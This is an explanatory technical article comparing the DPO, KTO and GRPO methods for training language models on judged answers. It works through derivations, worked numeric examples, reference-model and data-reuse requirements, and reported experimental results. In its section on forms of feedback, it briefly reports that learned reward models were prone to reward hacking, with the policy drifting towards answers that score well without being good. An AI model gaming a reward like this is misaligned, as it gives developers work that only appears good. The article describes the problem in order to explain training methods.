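# Offline preference optimisation with DPO and KTO compared with online GRPO: reference models and data reuse

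## How a language model is trained on judged answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are methods for training a language model on answers that people or programs have judged. Developers use them in post-training, after a model has learned to predict text and before its release. DPO and KTO are normally offline methods, in which the developer collects answers and judgements once and trains the model on that fixed set. GRPO is an online method, in which the model produces new answers throughout training and a reward model or a checking program scores them. DPO and KTO score every answer relative to a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage of training. GRPO can penalise the model for drifting away from the reference model, though some developers leave the penalty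 out.

### Answers as probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(first token | x) × π(second token | x, first token) × … × π(last token | x, all earlier tokens)

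An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Researchers call a model that assigns probabilities in this way a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a reward and adjusts. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt and the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action.

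The product of many probabilities shrinks towards zero, so programs add their logarithms instead. Small changes to token probabilities compound over a long answer. If training makes each token of a 1,000-token answer one per cent likelier, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times likelier. The natural log of that factor, just under 10, is the answer's log-ratio, which is the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

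A freshly pretrained model continues text, which is a different skill from answering a question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches much of that skill by continuing next-token training on good answers. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had contractors write demonstrations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports training on about 13,000 prompts for 16 passes. SFT raises the probability of every token in a demonstration with equal weight and includes no examples of what to avoid. The resulting model answers in roughly the right manner but still gives probability to both good and bad answers. Developers then typically make two copies of this SFT model. They continue training one, called the policy, and freeze the other as the reference model.

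### Forms of feedback

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label saying which answer is better. Comparisons became standard partly because people are poor at giving absolute scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt for little extra reading. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a fair share of any such dataset is noise or disagreement.

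A binary label marks a single answer as desirable or undesirable, as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button does, so it is simpler than a preference, which compares two answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that binary labels are more plentiful than preferences, and cheaper and faster to collect.

Scores come from a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. Developers usually train it on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, under which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

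P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward. A gap of 1 between the two rewards means a 73% chance of preferring A, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward for a given prompt changes nothing.

A verifier is a program that checks whether an answer is correct. For code, it runs tests. For mathematics, it compares the final result with a known one, and it must treat 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. Verifiers only work where somebody can specify correctness in advance. Within that range, they have an advantage over learned reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that learned reward models were prone to reward hacking in long training runs, meaning that the policy drifted towards answers that scored well without being good.

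One form of feedback can often be converted into another, so the form does not determine the choice of method. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) made pairs for DPO from the answers to each prompt that a reward model scored highest and lowest. On mathematics, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, and skipped prompts where the answers were all correct or all incorrect. GRPO learns nothing from such prompts either, since it uses the difference between each answer's reward and the average of its group. Ethayarajh and colleagues split n preference pairs into 2n separately labelled answers for KTO, though they acknowledge that this conversion is naive. Such conversions let experimenters compare methods on the same underlying judgements.

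### KL divergence and the training objective

A reward model is reliable only on answers resembling those it learned from. A policy that trains on reward alone can wander off to where the scores mean little, so developers charge it for leaving the reference model. The usual measure of how far it has gone is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio over answers from the policy:

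KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), summed over all answers y

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Training moves the policy to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The log-ratios are log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, using natural logarithms. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average of these log-ratios, weighted by the policy's probabilities: 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19. Swapping the two models gives 0.22, so KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on the direction in which it is measured. The first value is an average over the policy's own answers, so estimating it directly requires fresh answers from the policy, which an offline method does not generate.

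The KL-regularised objective puts reward and penalty together:

maximise, over policies π: (expected reward of answers from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) start their derivation of DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* from this expression. The coefficient beta (β) sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. In the two-answer example, suppose A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and beta is 1. Staying at 50/50 scores 0.50. Moving to 80/20 scores 0.61 (0.80 minus a penalty of 0.19), and giving A all the probability scores only 0.31 (1 minus 0.69). The best policy gives A about 73% and scores 0.62. If beta falls to 0.1, the best policy gives A more than 99.99%.

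The penalty is useful in several ways. Ziegler and colleagues wanted it to preserve some randomness in the answers and to keep the policy where the reward model was valid. In their writing-style tasks it also kept the text coherent and on topic, qualities the labellers had not judged. Rafailov and colleagues add that it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. But beta alone does not determine how far a policy moves from the reference model. In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments, runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, and the researchers began adjusting beta during training to reach a target KL.

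Online methods involve one more model, the old policy, which readers can easily confuse with the reference model. Generating answers is slow, so developers often produce a large batch with the current policy and then make several updates on it. The old policy is the snapshot that generated the batch. Its token probabilities are needed to correct for the mismatch between the policy that wrote the answers and the policy now training on them. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, put the difference in terms of time: the reference model stays frozen after SFT, whereas the old policy changes with every round of generation. (Some GRPO recipes do replace the reference model now and then, at much longer intervals.)

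### Offline, online, on-policy, off-policy

Offline and online describe when the answers are produced. Offline training uses answers from before the run, while online training generates and scores answers as it goes. On-policy and off-policy describe where the answers come from. An answer is on-policy if it comes from the current policy and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else, such as a person, another model, or an earlier snapshot of the same policy. Many writers merge the two distinctions because a typical offline dataset is also off-policy, but each can vary without the other.

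Offline answers can start out on-policy. In the standard DPO recipe, the developer samples both answers in each pair from the SFT model, then trains a policy that begins as a copy of that model. The fixed dataset is therefore a sample from the current policy at the first update, but it becomes less representative of the policy as training proceeds. A public dataset of other models' answers is off-policy from the start.

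Answers used in online training can be stale, meaning that the policy has changed since it generated them. Staleness is measured in updates. When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with GRPO, each round of generation produced 8,192 answers. The developers split these at random into 16 mini-batches of 512 and made one update on each. The first mini-batch was therefore used before the policy had changed, and the last was used after 15 updates. Researchers differ on whether stale answers still count as on-policy. Wang and colleagues include answers from the preceding snapshot, but others use a stricter definition that excludes them.

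Staleness grows when generation and training run at the same time. Generation uses most of the computing resources in reinforcement learning for language models, and *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) gives this as the reason for the recent move to asynchronous systems, where some machines write answers continuously while others update the policy. A single batch can then contain answers from different versions of the policy. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of a batch used at version 8 with answers from versions 5 and 7, which are three updates and one update old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay that builds up while a long answer is still being written from the delay while the finished answer waits in a queue.

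Training can fall anywhere on a continuous range from fully offline to fully online. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this range with a single parameter, s, which is the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the answers. Online training has s = 1 and offline training has s = ∞. The researchers also ran DPO with s = 5, 10 and 100, which they call semi-online.

Older papers may use "offline" and "online" differently. Ziegler and colleagues use the terms to describe how human labels were collected. Their policy generated new answers in both cases, but only in the online case did people keep labelling new answers and the reward model keep learning from them. Labellers preferred the policy trained with online labels 71% of the time on one summarisation task, but online labelling made almost no difference on the style tasks.

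### From PPO to GRPO

The 2019 work trained GPT-2, then a large model at 774 million parameters, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017. Five thousand human comparisons were enough to change the model's writing style, and people preferred its new output to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Summarisation took 60,000 comparisons, and the models mostly learned to copy well-chosen sentences. In 2022, InstructGPT applied the same steps, SFT, reward-model training and PPO, to GPT-3. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

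PPO took a lot of computation and was often unstable. DPO, published in May 2023, removed the need for a separate reward model and for generating answers during training. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online book on the field, that adoption took some months because practitioners first had to find suitable data and learn to use surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β used DPO in October 2023, followed by Llama 3 Instruct and several other well-known models. In 2024, KTO extended the offline approach to binary labels.

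GRPO appeared the same year, in DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning. Like PPO, it trains on fresh answers, but it drops the value model, a second network that predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. In its place, GRPO uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt as a baseline. The method spread after January 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1* reported that R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, with no SFT stage beforehand. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute GRPO's popularity to its success with reasoning models. By 2026, much of the engineering research was about running GRPO asynchronously.

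The methods differ considerably in how much memory and compute they need. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory for PPO. DPO in its simplest form needs two, but because the dataset is fixed, a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them and unload the model, which halves peak memory, according to Lambert. KTO adds an extra pass through the model on prompts deliberately paired with other prompts' answers, as a substitute for sampling from the policy that takes less compute. Online methods usually also need hardware for generating answers. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and at least 8 more for generation.

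| Method | Models in memory for training | New answers during training | What needs labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, reference model, reward model, value model | Yes | Comparisons between answers, to train the reward model |
| DPO | Policy, and the reference model or its stored log-probabilities | None | Which of two answers to a prompt is better |
| KTO | Policy and, in the standard version, reference model | None | Whether each single answer is good or bad |
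| GRPO | Policy; reference model if the KL penalty stays; reward model if there is no verifier | Yes, a group for each prompt | Correct results or tests for a verifier, or comparisons for a reward model |

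## What DPO and KTO require of the reference model and the data

With DPO, Rafailov and colleagues turned the KL-regularised objective, which is an average over the policy's own answers, into a loss that can be computed from stored answers. KTO keeps DPO's log-ratio but compares each answer with a moving baseline instead of a second answer.

### Deriving DPO from the objective

For one prompt x, the objective is the average of the following quantity over answers y from the policy:

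r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y) / β

Now take each answer's probability under the reference model and multiply it by exp(r/β), so that answers with high rewards gain weight. The new weights do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, called the normaliser or partition function, gives a proper probability distribution, π*:

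Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ), summed over all answers y

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms of the second line shows that r/β equals log(π*/π_ref) + log Z(x). With this in place of r/β, the reference model's probabilities cancel and the average becomes

KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. Ethayarajh and colleagues credit this closed form to reinforcement-learning papers from 2007 and 2019, before DPO. In the earlier two-answer example with beta at 1, it gives answer A a weight of 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36 and the other answer a weight of 0.5, so the probability of answer A is 1.36 / 1.86 ≈ 73%.

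For real answers the formula is useless as it stands, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 answers of ten tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues' contribution was to read the formula backwards, solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

Only the gap between two rewards counts in the Bradley-Terry model, and β log Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears. Write y_w for the preferred answer, y_l for the rejected one, and σ(u) for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−u). Then

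P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β × [log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l] )

where the log-ratios are those of π*. The last step is to put the policy in training in the place of π* and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood. The loss on one pair is

DPO loss = −log σ( β × [log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l] )

This is ordinary logistic regression, with a language model supplying the score. Rafailov and colleagues call β times an answer's log-ratio its implicit reward. They also proved that this rewriting loses no generality as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. Any reward function is then equivalent to the implicit reward of some policy, up to a shift for each prompt that doesn't change preferences.

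The DPO loss has no explicit KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit because it enters only through the reference model. Minimising the loss also optimises the original KL-constrained objective if the Bradley-Terry model describes the labels and the pairs cover the answers the policy might give. A fixed dataset may not cover all of those answers.

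### The gradient and the role of beta

Let m stand for the scaled margin, the expression inside σ. The gradient of the loss on one pair is

−β × σ(−m) × [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]

A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, with equal weight on both. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so m is zero and the factor σ(−m) is 0.5. The factor rises towards 1 when the rejected answer's implicit reward is much higher than the preferred answer's, and falls towards 0 when it is much lower. Rafailov and colleagues reported that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate into meaningless text.

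Beta sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model in the objective, and in the loss it multiplies the gap between the two log-ratios to give m, the model's log-odds that y_w is preferred. If a share p of labellers prefers y_w, the loss on that pair is lowest when m = log(p/(1 − p)). For a 73% majority, m is about 1, which requires a gap of 10 when beta is 0.1 and a gap of 2 when beta is 0.5. A larger beta therefore fits the same labels with a smaller departure from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

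That calculation assumes several labels per pair, but most datasets have only one. With a single label, p is 1, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of beta. Lambert describes DPO as stepping towards a solution at a KL distance set by beta, which is true of the ideal optimum. In a finite run, the distance also depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and how different pairs affect the same parameters, so the effect of a given beta has to be established by experiment.

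### A worked pair

Suppose beta is 0.1 and the two answers have these log-probabilities after some training:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −41 | −45 |
| Log-ratio | −1 | −7 |

The scaled margin is 0.1 × (−1 − (−7)) = 0.6. The loss is −log σ(0.6), or about 0.437, down from 0.693 at the start of training. The loss fell even though the preferred answer became less likely, at e^−1 or 37% of its original probability. The margin grew because the rejected answer's probability fell much further, to less than a thousandth of its original value.

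A policy with log-probabilities of −34 and −38 would have the same loss, with the preferred answer 403 times more likely than before and the rejected one unchanged. A policy with −50 and −54 would also have the same loss, even though both answers have become far less likely. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, not on their level. Since probabilities add up to 1, any probability the two answers lose goes to other answers, and the pair contains no information about which ones.

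The example is typical of practice. Lambert describes training runs in which both probabilities fall, but the rejected answer's falls further. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used open-source implementation, DPO typically works by making rejected answers less likely rather than preferred ones more likely. How much harm this does depends on which outputs gain the lost probability.

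DPO uses only one number per pair from its reference model, the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. In the same example, the bracket in the loss can be rearranged as the policy's gap, −41 − (−45) = 4, minus the reference model's gap, −40 − (−38) = −2. The reference model gave the rejected answer 7.4 times the probability of the preferred one, and the policy now favours the preferred answer by 55 to 1. The initial loss would still have been 0.693 if the reference model had favoured the preferred answer, because the loss depends only on how far the policy's gap has moved from the reference model's.

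Any model that assigns probabilities to the same tokens could serve as the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend the SFT model that generated the answers. When that model was unavailable, as is often the case for public datasets, they fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers alone and used it both as the reference model and as the policy's starting point. They did this to bring the reference model closer to the unknown source of the data.

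### KTO's loss for single answers

DPO uses the rejected answer as a baseline for the preferred one, but KTO has to get its baseline from another source. Ethayarajh and colleagues based the form of KTO's loss on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, become less sensitive to changes further from that point, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with money, the median person weighed a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain.

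The original value function contains an exponent that made training numerically unstable, so the researchers replaced it with the logistic function, which has a similar S shape. Writing z₀ for the reference point, the loss on one answer is

desirable answer: λ_D × [ 1 − σ( β × (log-ratio − z₀) ) ]

undesirable answer: λ_U × [ 1 − σ( β × (z₀ − log-ratio) ) ]

The weights λ_D and λ_U represent loss aversion. Both are 1 by default, so standard KTO has none.

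Unlike the reference model, KTO's reference point is a number, in principle the KL divergence of the policy from that model. KTO subtracts it from an answer's log-ratio. At the optimum π*, subtracting the KL divergence for the prompt cancels the uncomputable Z(x), as in DPO, and leaves the difference between the answer's reward and the policy's average reward on that prompt, divided by beta. KTO therefore compares an answer with the policy's average answer.

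KTO estimates the KL divergence from mismatched prompts and answers. Within a small batch, it pairs the first prompt with the second answer, the second prompt with the third answer, and so on, pairing the last prompt with the first answer. It computes the log-ratio of each mismatched answer, averages them and replaces a negative average with zero. Four mismatched log-ratios of 3, −1, 4 and 2 give a reference point of 2, which applies to every example in the batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoided the matched pairs because datasets often contain answers chosen for being unusually good or bad, with larger log-ratios than typical answers.

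*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* acknowledges that its estimate of the KL divergence is biased. The estimate averages over answers that the policy would almost never give to the prompts they are paired with, and it is shared between prompts whose true values differ, so Z(x) cancels only approximately. Small batches also make the estimate worse. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* recommends at least four examples per step on each device, and warns that accumulating a large effective batch from tiny steps still gives a poor estimate.

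Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that z₀ keeps a policy from lowering the loss on desirable answers by raising the log-ratios of all text indiscriminately, because z₀ rises with them. But the program treats z₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so z₀ only changes how strongly each example counts, and a training step does not directly push the policy to keep the KL divergence low.

KTO weights each answer's gradient by λ × β × σ(u) × (1 − σ(u)), where u is β times the difference between the log-ratio and the reference point z₀. The weight peaks where the log-ratio equals z₀ and shrinks towards zero on both sides, a property called saturation. With β at 0.1, an answer whose log-ratio is 50 away from z₀ has about 3% of the maximum weight. Distances this large are not unusual, since making every token of a 1,000-token answer 5% likelier produces a log-ratio of 49. DPO saturates only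 for pairs that the policy ranks correctly by a wide margin, so pairs that it ranks badly wrong keep nearly full weight.

### The same two answers, unpaired

We can label the two answers from the DPO example desirable and undesirable, and suppose that the reference point has risen to 2. Both weights are 1 and beta is still 0.1.

For the desirable answer, the log-ratio of −1 is 3 below the reference point, so the loss is 1 − σ(−0.3), or about 0.574. For the undesirable answer, the log-ratio of −7 is 9 below, so the loss is 1 − σ(0.9), or about 0.289. Both losses were 0.5 at the start of training, when all log-ratios and the reference point were zero, so the loss has fallen for the undesirable answer but risen for the desirable one. DPO's single figure of 0.437 does not show that rise.

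The reference point determines whether the deterioration shows. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that training a classifier to separate desirable from undesirable answers, with the implicit reward as its score, implicitly minimises the DPO loss. This method, BCO, sets its reference point halfway between the average implicit reward of desirable answers and that of undesirable ones. In a batch of only these two answers, the implicit rewards are −0.1 and −0.7, so the reference point is −0.4. The desirable answer lies above it despite having lost probability, and BCO, like DPO, treats both answers as improved.

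Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, prefer BCO's reference point to KTO's because, they say, it reduces bias and keeps an informative gradient for every example. They have no preference pairs, and fit a model to one user by treating that user's past writing as desirable text and other people's writing as undesirable text. They also found that when one class greatly outnumbers the other, a midpoint computed over the whole batch drifts towards the larger class, so they tracked the average for each class separately.

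### Imbalanced, noisy and contradictory labels

Real feedback seldom contains equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing the weights so that (λ_D × n_D)/(λ_U × n_U) lies between 1 and 1.5. For one desirable answer to every ten undesirable ones, that means λ_U = 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They found the range by trial. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on one mixture of datasets and 1 to 1 on another, and Hugging Face recommends staying between those two values. The range slightly favours producing good answers, which most benchmarks reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a ratio below 1 for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters more.

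Because KTO's loss saturates, it largely ignores a desirable answer with a very negative log-ratio. Such an answer may be mislabelled, but it may also be correctly labelled and hard to learn, so KTO can underfit. *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* therefore predicts that DPO will do better on preference data with little noise and few contradictions, and that KTO will do better when there is a lot of either. Where underfitting is a risk, the paper suggests a lower beta and more passes through the data. It calls KTO the natural choice for labels that are binary to begin with, especially imbalanced ones.

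Contradictory labels have a more precise analysis. Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, a and b, and a share p of labellers prefers a. The policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

π(a)/π(b) = ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β) × π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)

With a 60% majority and beta at 0.1, the first factor is about 58. If the reference model favoured b by 100 to 1, the trained policy still gives b 63% of the probability, even though the majority prefers a. Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as a worst case for DPO and prove that, with equal class weights, a KTO update always raises the probability of a relative to b.

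Whether DPO's result is a fault depends on the purpose of the reference model. The KL-regularised objective balances the labels against the reference model's prior preference, and here the prior is stronger, although the implicit rewards still rank a above b. In the same proof, KTO's update has no balance point at which a 60% majority stops changing the policy, so it tends to turn a narrow majority into a strong preference. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that resolving disagreements in favour of the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

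### The KTO experiments of 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO and KTO on Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and Llama models (7 to 30 billion). They trained the models on a mixture of three public preference datasets, splitting the pairs into single answers for KTO. GPT-4 judged the models' answers against the SFT targets. When SFT came first, KTO and DPO performed about equally at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better on all three Llama models, though the gap was statistically significant only at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and the two methods did not differ significantly on Pythia. DPO without SFT made the Llama models' answers much longer, and some of the answers rambled into invented conversations.

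A second set of experiments started from the SFT version of Zephyr-β and made one pass through UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with synthetic feedback. These are some of the scores on school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) and questions in several languages (TyDi QA):

| Training after SFT | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 |
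| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 |
| KTO, one answer from each pair | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 |
| KTO with DPO's logarithmic loss shape | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO in mathematics but 5.3 points lower on the multilingual questions. It kept most of its lead in mathematics and reasoning with half the answers removed, so the lead did not come from having seen both sides of every pair. The variant in the last row replaces 1 − σ with −log σ, which removes the saturation for answers on the wrong side of the reference point, and its scores fall close to DPO's. On this dataset, much of KTO's advantage therefore seems to come from ignoring the hardest examples. Noise in the labels would explain why that helps, though the researchers did not test this by varying the amount of noise.

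KTO also worked on heavily imbalanced data. With 90% of the desirable answers discarded and λ_D raised to 13.33, it still produced a better Llama-7B model than DPO did with the full dataset. On another dataset, keeping one answer per prompt removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the answers of the Mistral-7B model trained with KTO on the remaining data to the SFT targets 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO on all the pairs, though the two figures are within each other's margins of error. In a small human evaluation, with 214 comparisons per method, people preferred the fully trained KTO model's answers to the targets 72.9% of the time, against 62.1% for DPO, and this difference was significant.

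The main comparisons trained both DPO and KTO at DPO's default learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best at two to ten times that rate, so tuning the methods separately might have changed the margins. The comparisons also left out methods that generate fresh answers; the one PPO variant trained on the same fixed data. In *Humanline* (2025), Ethayarajh, Liu and Muennighoff describe online methods as generally stronger but report that modified offline losses can close the gap. KTO is still used where labels are naturally binary. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on its loss for training on code.

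### Reusing answers and storing reference values

Neither the DPO loss nor the KTO loss includes the probability with which an answer was originally generated. Computing the DPO loss requires two answers, a label showing which is preferred, and the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to each answer. The calculation is the same whether the answers came from the policy, an older model or a person. KTO requires less because its answers don't have to be paired.

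Repeated passes over the data are possible for the same reason. A label stays valid after an update because it describes the answer and doesn't depend on the policy. On the second pass, the policy assigns new probabilities to the old text, so the gradient changes too. It is smaller for pairs that the policy has already learned. In the worked example, DPO's weighting factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.35, and it would be 0.05 at a margin of 3.

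Hugging Face's KTO software makes three passes over the data by default, and its maintainers advise adding passes rather than raising the learning rate above 5 × 10⁻⁶. The losses set no limit on the number of passes, and old answers remain valid inputs. However, further passes can overfit the labels, and they add no information about answers missing from the dataset.

Each answer's reference log-probability is the same on every pass, so developers can store these values before training. For 60,000 preference pairs, that is 120,000 numbers, or about half a megabyte. DPO uses only the difference within each pair, so storing the differences instead would halve the total.

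Stored log-probabilities from the reference model remain valid only while both the model and the text stay fixed. Hugging Face's software does not allow stored values to be used with a reference model that it updates during training, and it does not support storing them for streamed datasets.

KTO needs a second set of stored reference-model log-probabilities, for mismatched pairs in which an answer follows another example's prompt. An answer's probability depends on its prompt, so the value stored for the original pair can't be reused. Hugging Face's implementation fixes the mismatched pairs in advance and keeps the examples in the same order, since reshuffling them would break the pairing.

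The reference point z₀ still changes during training because it depends on the policy's probabilities for the mismatched answers, which change with every update. KTO therefore runs the policy on those answers at each step, even when all the reference values are on disk. Ethayarajh and colleagues identify one case in which a developer can skip this computation. If the reference model has already had SFT on the answers that KTO treats as desirable, the estimate of z₀ quickly approaches zero, so the developer can set it to zero from the start.

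## What GRPO requires of the reference model and the data

Unlike DPO and KTO, GRPO needs a record of which model wrote each answer. For every token, it compares the current policy's probability with the one the old policy assigned when generating the answer. It also scores the answer against others that the old policy wrote for the same prompt. GRPO uses the reference model only in a penalty, which developers can leave out.

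### One update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO, describes the following procedure. The old policy writes a group of answers to a prompt. A reward model or verifier gives each answer a reward, and the program turns the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, A. The program then computes a ratio for each token:

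ρ = π(token | prompt, earlier tokens) / π_old(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% likelier since the old policy wrote it. The token contributes this amount to the objective:

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × k

The clip function leaves ratios between 1 − ε and 1 + ε unchanged and sets any other ratio to the nearer limit. The quantity k estimates the KL divergence from the reference model at that token. The program averages the contributions over each answer's tokens, then over the group's answers, and updates the policy's parameters to increase the result.

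DeepSeek used this procedure to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 answers per question, β set to 0.04 and one update per batch. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### Three comparison points

GRPO measures an answer or a token against three different things:

| Comparison point | What it controls | When it changes | Effect of leaving it out |
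|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | Which answers the update makes likelier, and which less likely | With every group | With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong answers no longer lose probability directly |
| Old policy | How far the updates on one batch can push a token | With every batch | None, if each batch gets a single update |
| Reference model | Total drift over the run | Never, or at long intervals | No charge for total drift; the rest of the update is unchanged |

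Only GRPO's reference model corresponds to the reference model in DPO's loss. The group average provides a standard for judging an answer, so it is closer to the rejected answer in DPO or the reference point in KTO. Neither offline loss has a counterpart to the old policy.

Limiting how far each batch can move the policy does not limit total drift. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.10 and each batch multiplies it by 1.2, the upper limit when ε is 0.2. After ten batches its probability is 0.62. Clipping never took effect, because the old policy was reset at the start of each batch. The KL estimate is measured against the original 0.10, so it has grown from zero to 0.98.

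The full algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* also has an outer loop that retrains the reward model on the policy's recent answers and replaces the reference model with the current policy.

### A group of eight answers

Suppose the old policy generates eight answers, and a verifier gives two a reward of 1 and six a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58, so the eight advantages add up to zero.

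At the first update the policy is still identical to the old policy, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has nothing to do, whatever the value of ε. The reward part of the objective is zero at this point, because the advantages cancel, but its gradient is not. The update pushes up the log-probabilities of tokens in the correct answers and pushes down those in the wrong answers, in proportion to the advantages. (In practice the ratios can differ slightly from 1 even here. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, point out that developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and that the two can compute different probabilities from the same parameters.)

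On a second pass over the same answers, with ε at 0.2, the probability of a token in one of the correct answers has risen from 0.30 under the old policy to 0.39, so its ratio is 1.3. The unclipped product is 1.3 × 1.73 = 2.25 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. The minimum, 2.08, stays the same if the token's probability changes slightly, so the token gets no gradient from the reward term.

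A token in a wrong answer can rise by the same amount, since training on one answer also changes the probabilities of similar text elsewhere. Its two products are 1.3 × −0.58 = −0.75 and 1.2 × −0.58 = −0.69. The minimum is now the unclipped product, which does depend on the token's probability, and the gradient pushes the token down. Tokens that have fallen give the mirror image:

| Change since the old policy | In a correct answer | In a wrong answer |
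|---|---|---|
| From 0.30 up to 0.39 (ratio 1.3) | No gradient | Gradient lowers it, with weight 0.75 |
| From 0.30 down to 0.21 (ratio 0.7) | Gradient raises it, with weight 1.21 | No gradient |

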